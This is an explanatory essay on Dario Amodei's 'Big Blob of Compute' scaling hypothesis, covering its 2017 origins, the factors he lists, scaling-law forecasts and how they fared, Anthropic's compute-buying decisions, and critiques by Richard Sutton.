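# Dario Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" Hypothesis and Its Use in AI Forecasting

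## What the 2017 document says and where the idea came from

The Big Blob of Compute hypothesis is the claim that progress in artificial intelligence depends on a handful of inputs: computing power, data, training time and a training goal that a model does not exhaust as it improves. On this view, clever new methods matter little unless they remove an obstacle that keeps those inputs from taking effect. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who now runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the idea down while at OpenAI in an unpublished document that he dates to 2017. Outsiders know about its contents mainly from two podcast interviews by Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* of August 2023 and *Dario Amodei* of February 2026.

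Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would have needed ten years to do this. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve a score called the objective function. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the objective is to predict text. The model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, averaged over a great deal of text, so lower is better. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word,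 and one that gave it one in a hundred scores 4.6. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, in a game or on a mathematics problem, and the objective is to earn a reward by reaching the goal.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that ties loss or performance to compute, data or model size. In its simplest form it reads

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C the compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, for instance, the loss falls by about 11 percent every time. The relation plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend to models that nobody has built yet. It also means that each further step takes ten times the compute of the one before.

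### From speech recognition to language

Amodei entered the field in late 2014, when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu. The group's job was to build the best speech recognizer it could, with plenty of data and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train neural networks. Amodei told Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024) that people at the time kept saying the field lacked the algorithms it needed. As a newcomer, he tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the recurrent network, a design that processes a recording step by step and carries a memory forward. He trained it for longer, gave it new data, repeated the old data less, and watched how long it took to overfit, that is, to memorize its examples and do worse on fresh ones. Each time, more layers, training or data gave a better recognizer. Talking to Patel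 in 2023, he gave the assignment much of the credit, because his team only had to make the recognizer work, whereas a postdoc has to produce an idea that looks new.

These were only impressions, since Amodei told Fridman that he measured nothing precisely in those days. At first he thought the pattern was specific to speech recognition. He met Ilya Sutskever just before Sutskever and others started OpenAI in 2015, and a remark of Sutskever's persuaded him that the pattern was broader: "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei likens the remark to a Zen koan, but "want" is figurative. He means that a network will improve if researchers give it good data and enough room, avoid numerical errors, and remove obstacles. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an influential forecast of rapid AI progress, repeats Sutskever's phrase and links to the 2023 interview.

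Over the next two years Amodei saw the pattern again in robotics and in Dota, a video game OpenAI used to test reinforcement learning. Many people regarded robotics as the counterexample. He replied that robot data is hard to get, and that the trend was the same within the data available. That is a fair reply, but it also shows how easily a defender of the hypothesis can explain away a counterexample by blaming a field's lack of progress on a shortage of one input, when the problem might be a missing method.

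Language removed the shortage, because text exists in huge quantities and predicting it requires more than grammar. A model needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". It needs some grasp of what Mary believes to continue a story in which she leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it unseen. Amodei says he held this view in the abstract until his colleague Alec Radford built GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Radford showed that a network trained to predict text could take on other language tasks after a little further training, which Amodei described as "halfway to everywhere".

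It is harder to establish how sure Amodei was in 2017, because his accounts differ. He told Fridman that he became convinced sometime between 2014 and 2017. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2, in 2019, gave him confidence, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* he said his group recognized scaling in 2019 and 2020. In 2026 he told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he put the chances at about 50/50. The later dates fit the published record better, since he and his colleagues published their first scaling law for language in early 2020 and extended it to images, video and mathematics later that year. The 2017 document therefore looks like a bet on a pattern that Amodei had noticed in several fields but had not yet measured carefully.

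### The seven factors

In both interviews Amodei recalled a list of seven things that matter. The two lists are not the same.

| August 2023 telling | February 2026 telling |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (size of the model) | Absent |
| Compute | Raw compute |
| Quantity of data | Quantity of data |
| Quality of data | Quality and breadth of data |
| Absent | Length of training |
| Loss function | An objective function that can scale |
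| Symmetries | Absent |
| Conditioning | Conditioning (numerical stability) |
| A factor he had forgotten, similar in kind to conditioning | Normalization (numerical stability) |

The count in the 2023 column is off because Amodei called the first group "the key four" but named five factors. Three more bring the total to eight. Treating the quantity and quality of data as one factor would restore the first group to four and the total to seven. He attached little weight to the count and said there could just as well have been five factors or nine.

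Some of the differences between the lists are smaller than they look, because model size, length of training and compute are tied together, and swapping one for another changes little. For GPT-style models, a standard approximation puts training compute at C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words, or pieces of words, that the model reads in training. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion word pieces give the 3 × 10²³ operations mentioned above. Amodei's version for Fridman, midway between the other two, listed bigger networks, longer training and more data. He compared these three ingredients to the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out.

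The difference between GPT-1 and GPT-2 helps explain the new emphasis on broad data. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, and that getting better at that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Generalization began with GPT-2, for which OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The objective function must be one the model can keep improving on, because a model stops learning from a goal once it has met it. By 2026 Amodei counted two kinds of objective as suitable, text prediction and reinforcement learning (RL). The reward in RL can come from checking the answer, as in mathematics and code, or from human judgments of quality. He had named both kinds in 2023, but then he treated text prediction as the easy route and RL as slower, since someone has to design the reward. He also said that if scaling stalled for no visible reason, he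 would suspect the objective. For example, a few rare symbols in a computer program may decide whether the code runs, while the loss gives most of its weight to the many ordinary ones.

The disappearance of symmetries is the more telling change, because it was the only item on the list about the network's design. A symmetry here is a change in the input that should either leave the output unchanged or shift it in the same way. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies one small set of weights across the whole picture, so what it learns about an ear in one corner holds in every other corner. A network without that property has to learn each position separately. The LSTM, a recurrent network common in the mid-2010s, has a similar symmetry in time because it applies one rule at every step. But it stores everything it has read in a fixed-size memory that it rewrites at each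 step, so it gradually loses earlier material. A transformer, the design behind the GPT models, can consult any earlier word in its context directly. In Amodei's picture, the LSTM blocked the flow of compute and the transformer unblocked it, though people dispute whether such an invention counts for or against the hypothesis.

Conditioning concerns the arithmetic of training. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter downhill on the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope. For a toy loss with two parameters, 50x² + ½y², a step of size η multiplies x by (1 − 100η) and y by (1 − η). x settles only if η is below 0.02, but then y shrinks by less than 2 percent per step, so the steep direction limits progress in the shallow one. Adam, an optimizer that most language-model developers adopted, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent slopes have been, which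 makes progress more even across parameters. Amodei used this example himself in 2023, although the published transcript has "atom" for Adam and "STD" for SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Numerical problems in training can be mistaken for the end of scaling. Amodei told Fridman of past cases in which models seemed to be leveling off because of numerical instability, which the developers then fixed.

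### What Amodei leaves unexplained

The hypothesis is an observation with no accepted theory to explain it. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that "we still don't know" why scaling works. He guesses that language contains patterns of every degree of rarity, from the order of nouns and verbs to the way a paragraph develops its theme, and that larger networks learn more of the rare ones. He compared this with the electrical noise in a resistor, whose strength falls off smoothly with frequency, and told Fridman the idea was "pure speculation". It explains why bigger models do better, but is less able to explain why they improve along such a smooth curve, which is the part he finds puzzling.

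The hypothesis also doesn't predict when a particular skill will arrive. Researchers can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but arithmetic and programming appeared abruptly as models grew. Amodei compares this to being able to predict average weather but not the weather on a particular day. Part of the abruptness may come from how people score answers. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer to a sum can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still gets the sum wrong, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't measure this progress. Amodei did not claim to understand the process. He had also misjudged the relative importance of the inputs in his hypothesis. After GPT-3, he thought that models had learned most of the essence of language and that adding RL might help more than further pretraining, but pretraining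 continued to produce gains.

The third gap concerns values. A model that learns to predict text learns what tends to follow what. Amodei pointed out that this doesn't settle what the model should do or care about, and he told Patel that alignment and values "are not guaranteed to emerge with scale". Even if the hypothesis is entirely right about capability, it gives no reason to expect a well-behaved system.

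### An unpublished document and its date

Amodei showed the document to only a few people. He told Patel that he had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction, kept the discovery secret and gave a patent to the British Admiralty. He said the example inspired him "a bit", though this might be self-aggrandizement. In August 2023 he thought he should probably release the document for historical reasons. No public copy seems to have appeared by December 2026.

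Nobody outside that small circle can therefore compare his recollections with the text, and he gave both accounts after large models had made the idea respectable. Some independent evidence supports the existence of the idea, though not its wording. One of Anthropic's co-founders, in a conversation the company released as *Building Anthropic*, recalls a talk with Amodei from before they worked together, in which he was "probably explaining the big blob of compute" along with parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain. This is consistent with Amodei's remark in 2023 that he had thought in terms of biological analogies five or six years earlier but had since grown skeptical of them.

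The evidence places the document only somewhere between mid-2017 and mid-2018. In the 2026 interview, according to a machine transcript from the transcription service Cockatoo, Amodei says that he wrote it in 2017 and that GPT-1 "had just come out", but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He consistently places GPT-1 in 2017, so he may be thinking of results he saw inside OpenAI before their release. In 2023 he had instead linked the document to the transformer paper, which Google researchers posted in June 2017, but he could not remember which came first. Any date in this range puts the document before GPT-2 and OpenAI's published scaling laws. The exact date matters because in mid-2017 Amodei would have had evidence from speech, games and robots, but much less from language.

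### What colleagues at OpenAI thought in 2017

Amodei mentions Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as possible forerunners of the idea. He regards "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as basically the same hypothesis. Gwern traces it to early neural network researchers, a few of whom believed that simple units and simple learning rules would produce intelligence at a large enough scale.

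Dated emails are better evidence for the climate of 2017. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of OpenAI's early emails, made public by a lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach "because we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of computers were worth having but less important. By June 12, 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". Large clusters had previously let a laboratory run many experiments side by side, but engineering advances had made it possible to join hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment, a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a public analysis from 2018 that Amodei worked on, describes the same change. It says that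 diminishing returns from spreading the work over more chips limited the value of large training runs until about 2016, and that new techniques and specialized hardware then raised that limit.

In an email to Musk on July 12, 2017, Sutskever went further. He wrote that the simplest old ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. If computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The email also asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, so Sutskever had a strong reason to stress hardware to Musk, who had money. But he was also writing to Musk in 2016, when he ranked ideas first, so his change of view was probably genuine.

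Sutskever's position was close to Amodei's but not identical. He thought compute mattered partly because of researchers' psychology. Breakthroughs, he argued, come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of anything slower. He still listed "several key ideas" as missing, including how to carry learning from one task to another, build curious systems and cope with unfamiliar situations. He expected people with enough hardware to find the right algorithms within a few years. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. In July 2017, Sutskever saw compute as the means of discovering the missing methods. Amodei describes his own document as making the stronger claim that few such methods were missing, and that training on broad enough data with a rich enough objective would give a model most of the skills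 on Sutskever's list.

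## How Amodei turns the hypothesis into forecasts and company decisions

Someone who accepts the Big Blob of Compute hypothesis has a prior, or a belief held before looking at the particular evidence, that AI will keep improving as long as its inputs keep growing, without a breakthrough that nobody can date. To make a forecast, this person projects how much compute the largest training runs will use in a future year, uses a measured scaling law to estimate the loss that this compute should produce, and guesses what a model with that loss will be able to do. Trends in spending and hardware support the compute projection, but the guess about abilities, on which every forecast date depends, has no comparable support.

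### From compute to loss

Amodei and Danny Hernandez projected the growth of training compute in "AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis of training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year and 300,000-fold in total. They thought it would be a mistake to assume the trend was about to stop.

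Growth in training compute slowed soon afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, took somewhat under 2,000 petaflop/s-days by Amodei and Hernandez's estimate. GPT-3, one of the largest runs of its time, came out 31 months later and took 3,640. At the 2018 rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in that time, but it only about doubled between these two systems. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for the leading models was growing four to five times a year. Amodei and Hernandez were therefore right that growth would continue, but they greatly overestimated the rate.

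The classic source on loss is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI. It found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, provided that researchers divide the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 percent. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to giving the correct next word a probability of about 13.5 percent. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17 percent. With a hundred times, the loss falls to 1.59 and the probability rises to about 20 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

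An error in the growth rate therefore shifts the forecast dates substantially. A million-fold increase in compute takes less than six years at the 2018 rate and about nine years at 4.5 times a year.

The exponent describes the models of 2020, and developers have since changed their training methods. The trend also cannot continue forever, because even a perfect reader could not predict everything people write. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that published curves were already starting to bend, although practical test results kept rising fairly steadily. He suggested that the last small gains in prediction might matter most, because they could be the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist.

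### From loss to dates

You can't determine from a loss of 1.59 whether a model can debug a program, so Amodei uses his own judgment to relate loss to ability. One of his measures is education. In 2026 he described to Patel a progression from smart high school student to smart college student to doctoral and professional work, with models further ahead in programming. He can then estimate when they will reach the next stage. The measure is crude, as he partly conceded in 2023 when he said that models reach the human range at different times for different tasks.

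Amodei also makes forecasts by extending the trend in a single ability across successive models, without using the loss. In 2023 Anthropic spent about six months with specialists studying the steps of a biological attack. The models usually failed to supply the know-how that an attacker could not look up, but they sometimes succeeded. Comparing them with earlier models, Amodei told Patel that there could be a real problem in two or three years, with perhaps 50-50 odds.

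His best-known forecast concerns a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. In February 2026 he gave this a 90 percent chance within ten years. He recalls that in 2019 he put the chance that scaling would lead there at about 50 percent. Moving from even odds to nine to one implies treating the evidence in between as nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The comparison is loose because the 2019 figure is a recollection and had no deadline.

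Amodei divided the missing 10 percent into two roughly equal parts. One part covers shocks such as turmoil inside the AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other covers tasks whose results are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning gets a clear reward when a program passes or fails its tests, but there is no such quick check for a novel, a plan for a mission to Mars or a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. Patel objected that if the models really generalized, it should not matter so much which tasks can be checked. Amodei answered that skills already carry over substantially from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, and that in the bad case they would carry over only partway. A war over Taiwan would only cut off the supply of compute, but this doubt bears directly on the hypothesis, which implies that broad enough training produces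 broad skill.

His numbers vary between occasions. Later in the same interview he put the ten-year forecast at 95 or 99 percent, and called one to three years a 50/50 hunch. In March 2025 he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 percent confident of reaching this level in two to four years. Both shorter windows close in early 2029, so his stated confidence for that date fell over eleven months, although he said progress in that period went about as he expected. These figures look like spoken impressions rather than calculated probabilities.

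### How the forecasts have done

| Made | Forecast | Stated odds | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RL might pay better than more scale | None; he "wondered" | Wrong, by his own account |
| August 2023 | In an hour's talk, a model passes for a generally well-educated person within two or three years | "Could happen" | Correct, in Patel's judgment |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | None | True at Anthropic and some customers, by his account |
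| March 2025 | Nobel-level models in two to four years | 70–80 percent | Open until 2029 |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses within ten years | 90 percent | Open until 2036 |
| February 2026 | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030 | "Hard for me to see" otherwise | Open |

Patel accepted in 2026 that the forecast about an hour's conversation had come true, but he found this unsatisfying because he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work. Amodei had warned in 2023 that a model could reach this level without taking over AI research or changing how the economy works, partly because companies need time to fit a new tool into their routines. The forecast was about how a model sounds, which is easier to predict than its value to an employer.

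Amodei was wrong about RL in 2020, but mostly about its timing, since RL later became a large second stage of training. In 2026 he told Patel that results on many kinds of RL task rise with the logarithm of training time, just as companies had reported for mathematics contests. That fits poorly with another of his guesses from 2023, that teaching models to do long tasks would take little additional compute.

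Amodei's forecast about code is the most disputed. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", without limiting this to particular companies, and said that AI might write essentially all of it within twelve months. Eleven months later he made a narrower claim to Patel, that the 90 percent had come true "at least at some places". He also said that people had misread him as predicting that 90 percent of software engineers would become unnecessary. His remarks at the Council support him on this, since he said there that programmers would still have to specify the design and judge whether it was secure.

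Patel objected more fundamentally that lines of code measure the wrong thing, since compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write nearly all the instructions a computer runs. He also mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 percent less productive. Amodei agreed that lines were a weak criterion. He estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. By his estimate, AI could write 90 percent of a company's lines of code while making the company only modestly more productive.

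Other forecasters did worse. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

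Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in early 2025 that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also lists his own misses. One concerns the guess about how a model's loss translates into abilities. He had failed to appreciate that on a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who sees the first rise as only two points of progress will expect just two more. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

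Forecasts with distant dates could miss by decades. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar award. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. Amodei thinks it "crazy" to say that the country of geniuses won't arrive by 2035. The researchers' error is a reason to distrust distant dates, but mathematical answers can be checked, so it is weak evidence about the hard-to-verify tasks that Amodei is least sure of. Todd's rule for extending the timelines that company leaders promise is based on short-range claims and may not hold over ten years.

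### What a stall would have meant

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei how he would explain it if scaling stopped short of human-level intelligence. Amodei began with practical causes. Developers might run out of data or find that the available compute wasn't enough. The network's design might be wrong, as it would be if everyone still used the LSTM. If every design failed too, he would blame the training objective and replace next-word prediction with some form of RL. He thought such a limit was unlikely, because the tasks models couldn't do no longer seemed different in kind from the ones they could do.

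Almost every explanation on this list is a shortage or defect in one of the hypothesis's own inputs. If progress had stalled, Amodei would have pushed his dates back, but he would have looked for an input to fix before concluding that the field lacked some basic idea. That makes his prior hard to overturn, so a forecaster who adopts it should decide in advance what result would count against it.

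### Two founding beliefs and a policy of secrecy

Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he attributes the decision to two beliefs that the group held more strongly than most of its colleagues: that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that compute alone doesn't give a model its values, so someone has to supply them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the scaling argument, but that he left because he thought they didn't take its consequences seriously enough. Both explanations are Amodei's own, and his company competes with OpenAI.

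Anthropic's method of "constitutional AI" follows from the belief about values. Developers write a set of principles and have the model answer a question. Another copy of the model checks the answer against the principles, and the developers train the model on the corrections. Amodei also cites early spending on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he says had no commercial value for about four years. The belief about compute, by contrast, implies that a company needs enormous sums of money to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic must sell its models to get them. When Patel asked whether this sped up the race, Amodei said that the downsides were "not zero" and that Anthropic had tried to choose the actions with the smallest downsides and largest benefits.

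Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret. Amodei calls improvements that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as owning more chips. In 2023 he told Patel that Anthropic told only the people who needed to know about each one, much as an intelligence agency would, so that very few employees could leak them all. This secrecy is compatible with his view that cleverness matters little, because a method can be minor in the history of AI and still be very valuable to the company that has it. On the Kaplan exponent, a method that doubles effective compute cuts the loss by only about 3 percent, but on a billion-dollar training run it's worth another billion dollars of compute.

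### Why Anthropic bought less compute than the forecast implies

In February 2026, Patel pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic should buy every chip it can get, given that a country of geniuses might arrive in one to three years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion on an annual basis. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order most of that compute well before it knew what its revenue would be. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would have $250 billion to pay the bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would have $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt.

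Amodei's confidence in the technology doesn't remove this risk, because revenue may lag behind what AI can do. He thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses". He could imagine a delay of five years, but doubted it would take that long. An AI might design a cure quickly, for instance, but somebody still has to test the drug, manufacture it and get it approved.

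The scaling law is also a reason for restraint. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion. If a company spent the same share on training in both cases, the Kaplan exponent implies that spending more than three times as much would lower the model's loss by about 6 percent. Patel replied that the gain matters if a competitor buys the $1 trillion of compute, and that he would happily pay $5 trillion for an actual country of geniuses, who could start their own companies if nobody hired them. Anthropic seemed to him to be buying compute as if it expected the trillions to be ten years away.

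Amodei rejected this. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So the industry was buying roughly what his forecast implied, even if no single company could safely do so. His answer is consistent, and it shows that he considers his own hunch, a 50/50 chance of success within three years, a poor basis for a purchase that would ruin the company if success came a year late.

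Some much larger companies were spending more freely. Jason Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) lists 2026 capital spending plans of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centers in November 2025.

### The charge that he underbought

By spring, this caution appeared to have left Anthropic short of compute. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes a memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and told investors that its own capacity was well ahead and growing faster. The figures for Anthropic are guesses by a rival that was courting those investors. But the newsletter also reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was often unavailable because too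 many people were using it. Anthropic's annualized revenue had meanwhile passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

It kept climbing, and Todd puts it at around $65 billion in September. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would have produced about $51 billion by the end of that month, so demand grew even faster than the rate Amodei had considered too risky to plan on. He had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, the demand surprised the company, and it scrambled for deals with SpaceX, Google and others.

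Buying compute late costs Anthropic more, because it pays higher prices for short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the $5.0 billion was spent in that same quarter, short-term compute made up about half of the total.

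EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, most of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion is counted from the same date, it averages a little over $100 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's September revenue, but about a tenth of the trillion a year that Amodei had refused to order. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. This only partly addresses Amodei's worry about paying for the compute if customers came late.

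On November 19, 2026, Amodei said that the $900 billion in commitments looks less enormous beside Anthropic's cash and annual revenue, and that the company forecasts its needs conservatively to avoid overestimating demand, according to Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026). The same day he told CNBC that it is difficult to predict how much compute the company needs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). He did not deny in either remark that Anthropic ran short. He had told Patel in February that he accepted the risk of having more demand than he could serve, and he still preferred that risk to buying too much.

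## The objections of Richard Sutton and François Chollet

Richard Sutton and François Chollet agree with Amodei that cheaper computing drove much of the progress in AI, but they reject his conclusions from it. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. Chollet is a software engineer and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar puzzles. He thinks a developer can use data to get high scores from a system that isn't intelligent.

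### What "The Bitter Lesson" argues

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which Amodei equates with his own hypothesis, argues that as the price of computation falls, general methods that can use the extra computing power overtake specialized ones. Most researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computing power grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

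Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that two kinds of method seem to keep improving indefinitely with more computation: search, which examines many possible moves or answers, and learning.

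Sutton's essay differs from Amodei's hypothesis on the role of human knowledge, and this difference turned out to be important. Both of Amodei's lists include the quantity and quality of data, and people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Sutton doesn't recommend collecting human knowledge in his essay. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

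### Why Sutton thinks language models are the wrong start

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton said that whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question. He said they use huge amounts of computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of that knowledge and lose to systems that get their data from experience.

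Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argues that it has no goal. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because "it doesn't change the world". Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong, so a model gets no feedback from ordinary use on whether what it has learned is true. Patel objected that next-word prediction does involve predicting and then correcting for surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. His reply describes a finished chatbot well but is less true of pretraining, in which the next word comes from someone else's text and each error changes the model.

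Sutton's alternative is an agent that lives in a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, and learns from whatever follows its actions. For distant goals he relies on temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from its present situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the estimate:

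V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a piece, and then raises the estimate to 0.62. With γ at 1 and no reward before the end of the game, the bracketed term equals 0.12, which reinforces the capture well before the game ends. Sutton thinks a founder who spends ten years building a company learns from signs of progress in the same way. The method might help with the hard-to-verify tasks that worry Amodei, but real outcomes must still occasionally correct the estimates.

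Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to the human knowledge they started with. His best example is AlphaZero, which improved on DeepMind's earlier Go program by learning without human games. His argument rests on a handful of cases, mostly games with simple rules. Anthropic and its competitors now build their best systems in the order he advises against.

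By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and their position had become more specific. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, provided the model keeps learning when people use it. Today's models mostly don't, because their weights (the parameters that training adjusts) stay fixed after release. Simply switching learning back on causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages what the network had already learned. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. He now describes language models as an amazing breakthrough that covers "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

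Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that people misread his essay if they think it dismisses clever algorithms. He wants "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation", and he thinks an important one is missing. His hypothesis differs from Amodei's on this point, although their documents are similar.

### Amodei's reply and the gap he concedes

Patel paraphrased the objection to Amodei, asking why these systems would need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser if they had the core of human learning. Amodei replied, "There is a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter."

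Amodei denied that Anthropic builds RL environments to teach skills one at a time. He expects RL to generalize as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks, much as broader text produced broader ability in the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Around the time of that earlier step, he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Sutton had rejected this kind of explanation a few months before Amodei's remarks, telling Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". When a network does generalize, he said, researchers have adjusted it until it did. The two men partly disagree about whether the algorithm or the researchers produce generalization. If researchers can reliably get it by choosing broad data, Sutton could be right about the algorithm without undermining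 Amodei's forecast.

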